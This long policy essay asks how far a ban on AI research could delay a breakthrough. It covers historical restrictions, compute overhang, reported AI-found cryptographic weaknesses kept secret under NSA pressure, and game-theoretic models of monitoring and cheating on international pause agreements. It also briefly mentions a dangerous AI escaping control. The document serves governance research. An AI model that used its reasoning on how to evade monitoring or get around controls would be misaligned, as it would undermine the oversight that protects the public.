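The largest omission may be that enforcement can weaken. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last as long as necessary but admit that this may not be practical. Barnett lists several ways control could weaken, including smuggled chips, states that refuse inspection, and training spread across many small clusters. He considers weak enforcement reversible but algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A government that resumes inspections after a lapse cannot make people forget what they learned during it. If research returned to its old pace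 for one year, researchers would do as much work as in 20 years at 5 percent of that pace.

If the ban weakens even gradually, the delay is much shorter. Suppose research runs at 5 percent of its normal pace in the first year, 10 percent in the second, and another five percentage points more each year after that. Without luck, a discovery that is one year away at the normal pace arrives after 5 years 10 months, instead of the 20 years it would take if the pace stayed at 5 percent. One that is five years away arrives in under 14 years instead of 100.

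To compare the inputs, the next table changes one at a time, with luck included:

| Change to the example | Chance of discovery within ten years |
|---|---|
| None: 5% pace, with 20%, 40% and 40% on one month, one year and five years | 39% |
| Pace halved to 2.5% | 30% |
| Pace doubled to 10% | 53% |
| No chance that the discovery is only a month away (50% on each of the others) | 24% |
| 40% chance that it is a month away (30% on each of the others) | 55% |
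| Pace starts at 5% and rises by five points a year | 74% |

Weakening enforcement changes the estimated delay most, because research is running at half its old speed by the tenth year. The chance that the discovery is very close has the second-largest effect, slightly ahead of a twofold error in the starting pace. This ranking depends on the sizes of the changes. In the basic formula, a tenfold error in the pace shifts the date exactly as much as a tenfold error in the remaining work.

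For a compute cap, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress usually matters most. In the example, varying that rate changes how long the cap lasts from under two years to 25. The estimate of the compute needed at the start matters more only if it could be wrong by several factors of ten, as it would be if Byrnes is right.

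## What past restrictions did to discoveries that were close

Past restrictions provide a rough check on these estimates. For each one, this section describes how near the discovery was, what the restriction barred, who continued the work, how long the delay lasted, and who eventually made the discovery. None of these restrictions was a worldwide ban with inspectors, so they mostly show what weaker measures can do.

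### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that researchers in Europe had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933, saw that if each split atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons might split further atoms in a chain reaction. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether uranium released enough neutrons to do this.

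The answer was only weeks away. A group around Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and another under Frédéric Joliot in Paris were both looking for the neutrons. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wrote to Joliot on 2 February to suggest that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the neutrons turned out to exist. Fermi also wrote to Joliot two days later, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot did not reply to Szilard. In March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and the Columbia group independently found the same within days.

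Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, the number that would decide whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival laboratory in Washington. Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, feared losing credit and funding, and thought a bomb was many years away. They had also seen a false American news report that a laboratory there had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments. One laboratory's refusal had ended the scheme, which delayed publication by a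 few weeks at most.

A second attempt, in 1940, went better. That spring Szilard persuaded several authors to hold back their papers, and in the summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Smyth, in the official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, called the arrangement very successful and stressed that it was entirely voluntary. The *Physical Review* did not print the withheld papers until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

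One of the withheld results, a way to make plutonium, stayed hidden for months at most. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would probably undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route in Germany in July, and by December a British physicist was recommending research on plutonium.

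The other result was a measurement by Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he eventually complied. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and switched from carbon to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Germany's project also lacked money and priority, so the missing figure was probably not its only obstacle. Still, a rival who has wrongly ruled something out has no reason to look again, so secrecy can last much longer than it would for an idea that many people are pursuing.

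Breit's committee restricted publication, but American research continued. By November 1941 the government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium work. It then spent about $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945. The secrecy therefore did little to delay the bomb, and any delay it caused was in other countries.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that the technique might create dangerous microbes. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, they asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards in 1973, and in July 1974 a committee of the academy called on researchers to suspend a large category of experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on safety rules under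 which most of the work could resume.

Laboratories already had the tools for the barred experiments, so those experiments were very close. The halt lasted about seven months, and almost everyone seems to have observed it. The rules that followed caused further delays because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned them into guidelines for the researchers it funded. Some dangerous experiments still require a safety committee's approval, according to Nautilus.

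These guidelines affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and later had to repeat its work. A Harvard group went to a military laboratory in England because it had no access to a suitable high-security laboratory at home. Genentech, a new company, won the race in 1978 with a gene that its partners had built chemically. The guidelines barely restricted this method but were stricter about genes taken from human cells, which gave Genentech an advantage. The rules probably delayed the field by a year or two.

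The 1974 pause shows that scientists can stop work they are eager to do, at least for a few months, though opinions differ on whether it was worthwhile. Reason's *Another Pointless Human Gene-Editing Moratorium* treats it as a needless precaution that encouraged opponents of the technology. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compares the biologists' appeal with the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers to pause for six months. No leading developer did so. The biologists of 1974 included many of the people who would have done the experiments, they depended on a few public funders, and they had no products to sell yet.

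### Embryonic stem cells

The best measurements come from a much milder restriction. Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo a few days old (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, with money from the company Geron. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money but had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

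Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much this slowed American research. They counted the citations each year to 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, as a measure of the research that built on them. They compared citations from the United States with those from other countries, before and after the policy.

American science might have been losing ground anyway, so the researchers compared stem-cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also had its breakthrough in 1998 but faced no new restrictions. Any fall in the American share of stem-cell research beyond the change in the American share of RNA interference research could then be attributed to the policy. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

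Overall, American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Relative to foreign research, it was about 51 percent lower in 2001, 59 percent lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent lower from 2004 to 2007. In the last of those years the gap was no longer statistically significant. If citations are a fair measure of research, these figures imply that Americans did about four years of the expected work in seven years, or about 0.6 of the expected pace.

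The recovery in stem-cell research came from researchers with other resources. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average and then recovered almost completely, while output at other institutions fell by 46 percent and recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not in later years. Other researchers did less of the work, including a scientist at the Salk Institute who said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort because a separate laboratory took so much time and money.

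The estimated fall in 2001 is puzzling, because Bush announced the policy in August and papers take six months or more to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the NIH stopped reviewing applications for this research. The results also depend on the comparison. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem-cell research as the comparison instead, American output was clearly lower only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because scientists could easily move from one kind of stem cell to the other.

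A later study found no significant effect on the total. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34 percent of them, the same share as for RNA interference and more than the 29 percent for other stem cells. Both studies find a slow start followed by a recovery, so they disagree less than their main results suggest. A count over the whole decade gives the most weight to the later years, when most papers appeared.

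Vakili and colleagues also identified ten countries with stricter laws, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. These laws typically made the research illegal. The ten countries produced 28 percent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells, about two fifths of the share one might expect. More permissive countries, such as Britain, Israel and Singapore, gained most of the share that the restrictive countries lost. Scientists in China, India and Brazil said in interviews that foreign reluctance had given them an opportunity. National restrictions therefore reduced this research much more at home than worldwide.

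In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto found a way to make cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells without using embryos, by adding four genes to skin cells from mice. The following year his laboratory and Thomson's both did this with human cells. Yamanaka had wanted to avoid using embryos, so ethical objections may have hastened his discovery. But he chose his candidate genes from others' research on embryonic stem cells, and a complete worldwide ban on that research would have made his work harder. Furman and colleagues measured the delay to the restricted research. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a wholly new line of research like Yamanaka's, which reached much the same goal.

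### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The gene-editing tool CRISPR had been available since 2012. In 2015 another Chinese group reported editing human embryos. At a summit that December, leading scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled. Chinese guidelines also forbade such pregnancies.

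He Jiankui and a small team created gene-edited babies within three years of the 2015 summit's statement that it would be irresponsible to do so yet. He could do it that soon because almost no scientific work remained. Others had already published the method, and he needed only an ordinary laboratory, a fertility clinic and willing parents. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

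He Jiankui's editing of two girls' genes when they were embryos is the clearest case of a restriction only delaying a discovery that was already close. It is less clear that his success mattered much. He had meant to copy a natural mutation that protects against HIV, but the girls' edits did not match it, and no wave of imitators followed in the next few years. But if a single dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe, a ban on AI research would have to stop every person like him.

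### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, described the idea in an internal paper in 1970. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

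The secrecy hardly delayed anyone. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA system, essentially Cocks's method, in 1977. Neither group knew of the British work. Diffie and Hellman published six years after Ellis's paper, and RSA came only four years after Cocks's solution, which is consistent with Merton's work on multiple discovery. The work required only mathematics and a few talented people, and no law prevented outsiders from doing it.

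GCHQ also made little use of its discovery, partly because computers were still too slow and expensive. The public version spread to banks and browsers because thousands of people could build on it. A secret discovery may therefore have little effect for years. This would make an underground AI group less worrying if a superintelligence also needed thousands of people to put it to use.

American attempts to control the technology came later and mostly failed. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned researchers that discussing their work at a conference might break the arms export laws. They went ahead anyway. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials decrypt messages. It also investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose free program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, but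 dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Barnett and colleagues cite the collapse of these controls within five years as evidence that governments cannot hold back a valuable technology. But by the 1990s the methods had been in print for more than a decade. The episode is therefore good evidence of what happens when a state tries to recall published software, including AI models whose weights are already public, but weaker evidence about discoveries that nobody has made.

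### Decades of restraint: cloning and psychedelics

Human cloning seemed close in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries outlawed cloning people. The United States withheld federal money but passed no national ban. A few committed people kept trying. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced evidence. Almost three decades after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

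Technical difficulty, rather than restraint, caused some of that delay. Scientists took until late 2017 to clone monkeys by the same method, and they lost many embryos and pregnancies, so human cloning was further off in 1997 than most people thought. Since the monkeys were cloned, the remaining obstacles have been mainly legal and moral. The people willing to defy the rules were not those most able to do the work, which is some evidence that researchers committed enough to break a ban may lack the necessary skills.

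Research on psychedelic drugs was much further along when it stopped. By the mid-1960s scientists had published more than 1,000 papers on LSD and similar drugs, many of them about treating patients. In 1970 American law put these drugs in the most restricted category, and a United Nations treaty followed in 1971. Licensed research remained legal, but funding and permission became so hard to get that studies in people nearly ceased. The next American study to give a classic psychedelic to volunteers began in 1990, and research did not revive in earnest until a 2006 psilocybin study at Johns Hopkins University.

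Many people kept working with the drugs outside the universities. The chemist Alexander Shulgin, who had a government licence to handle banned drugs, invented scores of new ones in a laboratory behind his house, and underground therapists treated patients. But nobody could run a large controlled trial underground, so whether the drugs work as medicine remained an open question for more than a generation. Licensed universities ran the trials after regulators relented. The drugs were cheap and easy to hide, but the restriction held back research that needed hospitals, money and openness.

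### Neural networks: a test without a ban

AI has had a long setback of its own, without any legal ban. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved what the simple neural networks of the time could not do. Funding for neural networks shrank, and most AI funding went to programs built from symbols and rules. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a 2022 essay on abandoned technologies, suggests that this early commitment may have delayed neural networks by decades, because the available hardware suited the symbolic approach.

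A few people persisted, including Kunihiko Fukushima and later Geoffrey Hinton, and by the late 1980s they had many of the essential methods, such as backpropagation. Neural networks began to dominate AI only in 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained for about a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. They also needed a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, which had existed for only a few years.

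It is hard to say how much of the 43 years was due to the lack of money. With more funding, researchers might have found better algorithms sooner, but the chips and data would probably still have arrived late, since other industries paid for them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists these periods of low funding, the "AI winters", among the plausible cases of restraint that the organization has not investigated.

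The episode supports both sides of the argument about a ban. A handful of committed researchers kept working and had the ideas ready when the computers they needed became available. But they could not produce those computers themselves, and for two decades their ideas were of limited use without them. If a ban left chip production untouched, researchers who kept working would again have to wait for the hardware, but for much less time.

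### Have societies ever given up a large reward?

Barnett and colleagues think restrictions last only when a technology has good substitutes or pays off slowly. They cite failed restrictions on encryption, nuclear weapons, the printing press and the export of industrial machinery from Britain in the early nineteenth century. Smugglers defeated the British export restrictions by taking the designs abroad.

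In all four examples, somebody had already built the technology. The restrictions tried to stop it from spreading, which is much harder than stopping its invention, because someone copying a technology knows it can be built and can often obtain a working model. The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks, because most states that considered or began weapons programmes gave them up. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* counts between 31 and 38 such programmes. Alliances, treaties and cost all played a part in states giving up, and a country under another's nuclear protection had a partial substitute for its own weapons.

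From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This case, from Grace's list of restrained technologies, fits the theory badly because a vaccine would have brought a large benefit fairly quickly and no other vaccine could have replaced it.

Her colleague Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reviews three more cases that the research group AI Impacts had studied. Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. American safety rules raised the cost of building nuclear power plants about tenfold. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid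 vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa found that much of the restraint came from social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Norms can also weaken suddenly. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke a taboo by publishing a paper on cooling the planet, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

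He also sees a serious weakness in his own cases. The benefits were enormous, but they were spread across society, and it is unclear whether any company or government could have kept much of them. Pfizer would have sold about as many covid vaccines two months later. This favors the theory of Barnett and colleagues, which is about rewards to whoever adopts the technology. The strep A vaccine has the same problem, because most of the people it would save are poor.

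In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States strictly regulates drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing. They think it regulates most of these far too much, and that it would be absurd to restrain useful technologies but not the one that could kill everyone. Their examples show that governments are willing to slow valuable industries. But most of those industries still exist, so the examples are better evidence that restrictions can delay a technology than that they can prevent it.

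Neither side has an example of a society preventing the invention of a technology whose builder could expect a quick, huge and private reward. Few technologies fit that description, so the lack of an example proves little. Investors appear to think AI fits it. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay that draws hope from nuclear regulation, objected that AI is harder to regulate than power plants because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and recover its costs a few years later.

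Yudkowsky and Soares deny there is any reward, because they expect a superintelligence to kill its builder too. Whether Barnett and colleagues' theory applies to AI therefore depends on what governments and researchers come to believe about the danger. The fission case suggests that such beliefs can change quickly. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit in 1940 that six months earlier he would have opposed censorship.

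### What the record leaves out

The cases here come from a record that omits the most important ones, because if a restriction prevents a discovery completely, nobody knows there was anything to discover. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* argues that people underestimate how often restraint works, since dangerous weapons become famous if somebody builds them and otherwise end up in footnotes. Even when a record survives, later readers may assume that the technology would never have worked.

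That assumption is sometimes correct. The essay's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive and dangerous, and a French hovertrain. A list of abandoned projects will contain many bad ideas, so its length does not show how often societies give up good ones.

Secrecy also hides cases where restrictions failed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme for almost two decades. If GCHQ had never released its papers, historians would date the discovery of public-key cryptography to 1976. Researchers who succeed in secret have good reasons to say nothing. Historians therefore undercount both the discoveries that bans prevented and those that people made despite a ban, and they cannot tell which undercount is larger.

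### Which cases resemble AI

The likeness of each case to AI depends on what the work cost, how easily people could hide it, and what the first to succeed could expect. This table gives a rough judgement of each:

| Case | Cost of the work | Ease of hiding it | Reward for being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939–1940 | Low for measurements, enormous for a bomb | Easy for papers, hard for factories | Possibly decisive in war |
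| Recombinant DNA | Low | Fairly easy | Scientific fame, later large profits |
| Embryonic stem cells | Moderate | Hard, since scientists wanted to publish | Fame and possible treatments |
| Gene-edited babies | Low | Easy until the announcement | Fame, then prison |
| Public-key cryptography | Almost nothing | Very easy | Modest at first, large later |
| Human cloning | Moderate, with many failed pregnancies | Possible for a private clinic | Small |
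| Psychedelic research | Low for drugs, high for trials | Easy for drugs, hard for trials | Small while the drugs were illegal |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Enormous for training, low for many experiments | Hard for data centres, easy for ideas | Very large, unless the AI escapes control |

Fission is the closest match to AI, because a few people with modest equipment could make the key discoveries but only a large state could build the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that several studies have compared 1938 to 1945 with the present, when researchers expect much more powerful AI soon. The comparison supports controls on hardware. A uranium plant is at least as hard to hide as a data centre, and the treaty system that followed the war relies on inspecting such plants. But a finished AI model, unlike a bomb, could be copied onto a portable drive.

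If the missing breakthrough is an algorithm that works on small computers, public-key cryptography is the better comparison. Mathematicians needed no permission, money or large machines to find it, and GCHQ's secrecy about its own earlier discovery did not stop them. But this case does not show how a ban would have worked, since nobody prosecuted Diffie and Hellman or closed their department.

The stem-cell figures are the only careful measurements here of how much research slows, and they come from a restriction that left the work legal. Research continued at 60 percent of its expected pace after a funding limit, and at about 40 percent in countries with stricter rules, far above the 5 percent used in many of the calculations for an AI ban. Those researchers could still publish, find private donors or work with colleagues abroad, and a treaty like MIRI's would try to prevent all three. Psychedelic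 research, which nearly every country restricted under similar rules, came much closer to a standstill. A forecaster who expects an AI ban to hold research to 5 percent of its old pace is therefore assuming a ban more like the drug treaties than the Bush policy. That forecaster has to explain why governments would enforce it as consistently when the rewards for cheating are so much greater.

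## If a breakthrough is one step away when the ban begins

A ban would have the most trouble preventing a discovery if somebody already has most of the answer when it begins. Slowing research to 5 percent of its old pace would stretch one month of remaining work to 20 months, but only if that work depends on what the ban takes away. The last step might be an afternoon's experiment on a few chips, a training run on a million chips, or a decision to switch on a finished model.

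### An idea, a result or a finished model

Suppose someone has had the crucial idea but has not tested it when the ban begins. The ban takes away the large computing cluster, the colleagues who might have helped and the journal that might have published the result, but the person still has the idea. If a small experiment can test it, as one could with the transformer, only the law and the fear of getting caught stop the person from running it.

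But the person cannot know that this is the right idea. When a ban begins, thousands of researchers will have untested ideas, nearly all of them worthless. Anyone who broke the law to test one would risk prison for something that would probably fail. This uncertainty makes the ban more effective, but it disappears as soon as somebody runs a successful test.

A team that has a working result but has not published it is therefore more dangerous. A ban forbids the team to publish the method or use it in a large training run, and officials can seize the code and experiment records. But the people who wrote the code could probably write it again from memory, much faster than the first time. How much this matters depends on how many people know the method and how large a computer they need to use it.

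If someone has already trained the model but not released it, no research remains for the ban to stop. The ban can forbid the owner to run, copy or publish the model, but the weights are still on a disk. A few chips can run a model that took 100,000 chips to train. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. That would require more invasive inspections.

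A finished model is in one respect easier to contain than an idea. If the owner keeps the weights in a few guarded data centres, officials can lock them away or delete them. Nobody can memorise the weights, so replacing them would take another large training run. But officials would have to account for every copy, and they may never be sure that they have.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

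A current example of an unpublished result comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

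Private talks about the problem had been going on since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, they were close to one step away, and that step mainly required more chips.

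The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA wanted them to continue only through tightly defined teams that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

Reports conflict on whether the companies complied. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. Their joint statement does not mention a pause, and the news agency AFP wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that the statement appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing.

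In the statement, the companies cite the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser also argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

The double discovery gives her some support, because if two companies could find such weaknesses in recent months, a third group might soon do the same. But both are American companies with similar models and enormous computing resources, so their success is weaker evidence of what a rival with fewer chips could do. They have also withheld the dates, so outsiders do not know the time between the discoveries, which would be one of the best clues to how long the secret might last.

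Her argument is also stronger for cryptography than for superintelligence. Cryptographers already have replacement standards, so an early warning gives people time to switch. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Nobody has anything comparable ready in case someone becomes able to build superintelligence. Finding the method early would help only if safety researchers learned something from it they could not learn more safely.

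The method has apparently stayed secret, but rumours got out that something existed. Mowshowitz gives a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. On 30 November Anthropic published four theoretical papers on a different subject, lattice cryptography, and a group of more than 20 cryptographers found that the papers posed no short-term danger. One critic called the weeks of secrecy before those papers shameful and blamed it for needless panic. Two days later the NSA issued its warning, prompted by the withheld findings.

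In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) wishes everyone had waited patiently for Anthropic to disclose the lattice results. People are unlikely to be more patient about a rumoured route to superintelligence. Even a vague rumour would convince committed researchers that the search was worth the risk.

Guarding the results may not be enough if a model helped find them, because a thief who stole the model might find the same weaknesses again without seeing the company's notes. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

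The US government already has some informal control over unreleased models. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines them more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. Officials can therefore intervene between training and release without a ban, at least when companies cooperate.

### Why the last step can get shorter

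The last step of a discovery can get easier during a ban even if nobody does forbidden research. Factories may keep making chips, and researchers in neighbouring fields may publish useful mathematics. Suppose that when the ban begins, a training run would take 90 days on a certain share of the world's AI chips. If the chips' total computing power doubles every six months, then two years later the same share could finish the run in under six days.

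Chips or ideas that pile up this way create an overhang, which is capability that developers could gain quickly once a restriction ends. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman focuses on training compute and measures the overhang by how much more of it developers could use if they wanted to and the law allowed it. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. If the supply of chips keeps pace with that rate during a two-year halt, developers could increase training compute 25-fold when the halt ends.

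Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or fails to stop someone, and developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

He describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers quickly return to an underlying curve of progress. In the other, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause delays them by two years. He expects the truth to be somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

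He asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same amount of computing would have been. If it would have been much weaker, chips alone cannot make up for years of missed research. He also expects that a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. A pause interrupts this learning and may also cause companies to lose revenue, investment, staff and data from users, so he thinks full catch-up is even less realistic than it first appears.

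Whether a limit ends suddenly depends partly on how legislators write it. A fixed expiry date makes a rush likely the day after. A limit could also end suddenly if a court struck it down or a government repealed it after an alarming advance abroad. Stein-Perlman suggests replacing a temporary ceiling with safety audits of training runs, or perhaps with a ceiling that rises gradually.

Both models predict almost the same date for a breakthrough that is one month away, because the remaining work would take at most about a month once research resumes. They differ on how much computing power the discoverers could use immediately. With a large overhang, they could apply the new method in a far bigger training run than anyone could have attempted before the ban. Safety researchers and governments would then have very little time to react, at the stage when Stein-Perlman thinks extra time is most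 valuable.

### How growing computing power could end an agreement

Growing computing power can also weaken a pause before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, while their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed again grows with the square root of computing power, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

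In the model, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to close a six-month lag and reach the leader's frozen level. The follower does its own research and also picks up ideas from the leader, which close about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. Catching up takes 12 months because these borrowed ideas, which account for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, contribute less as the gap narrows.

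If the follower's own research speed stays constant while it catches up, the time it needs is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

Here G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. G stays the same during the pause, but a grows with the number of chips, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. Gan's full model also lets research speed up during the catch-up.

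Whether the agreement survives depends on what each country gains from it. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race openly, and 3.2 if it cheats in secret and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, because a 32 percent chance of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of 3.2 average about 2.5, the payoff from complying.

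A shorter catch-up time gives inspectors less time to reach that 32 percent, so they have to work faster, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
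| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay it, even though neither has cheated and the gap between them has not changed.

The agreement lasts longer if it also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. Cooperation then carries less risk of catastrophe and is worth more to both countries, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, but at double the cost it never begins. It also never begins at the original cost if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

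These dates come from a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and calls the other national values illustrative as well. In the model, being overtaken at the frozen level also counts as a decisive loss, even though the leader would still reach the final milestone first in the main scenario. When Gan replaces the example's risks with the higher ones from the underlying scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The general result, that growing computing power shortens the time to respond, is more robust than any of the dates.

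Gan's standard of deterrence is also rather weak for a technology that might kill everyone. A country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. With the payoffs in the example, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives only a 49 percent chance of catching a cheater in time, even at the start of the pause.

The catch-up time shrinks because the stock of chips grows. If a ban also stopped that growth, and nobody found better methods, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. MIRI's draft treaty would let the coalition limit yearly chip production to replacing ageing chips and a modest expansion for approved uses. With that limit, the catch-up time should still shrink, but much more slowly. Better algorithms could also shorten it, which is another reason for a ban to cover research.

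If chips do keep accumulating, inspectors need to get faster. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret project would be quick enough at the start of Gan's pause but too slow by month 12, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

### Starting before anyone trains a dangerous model

The simplest way to prevent a dangerous model is to begin the ban before anyone has built it. Scher and colleagues favour this, partly because dangerous abilities are hard to predict. They also worry that a model able to do much of AI research itself could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware. Waiting would let chips spread more widely, and governments might use the time to build secret data centres.

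An early ban also has drawbacks. It has to last longer to cover the same period of danger, and people lose more of the benefits of better AI. Governments may also refuse to act until the danger is obvious. If Stein-Perlman is right that time is most valuable shortly before dangerous AI is built, a ban could start too early to do the most good, because safety researchers would spend the delay studying models that differ greatly from the dangerous ones.

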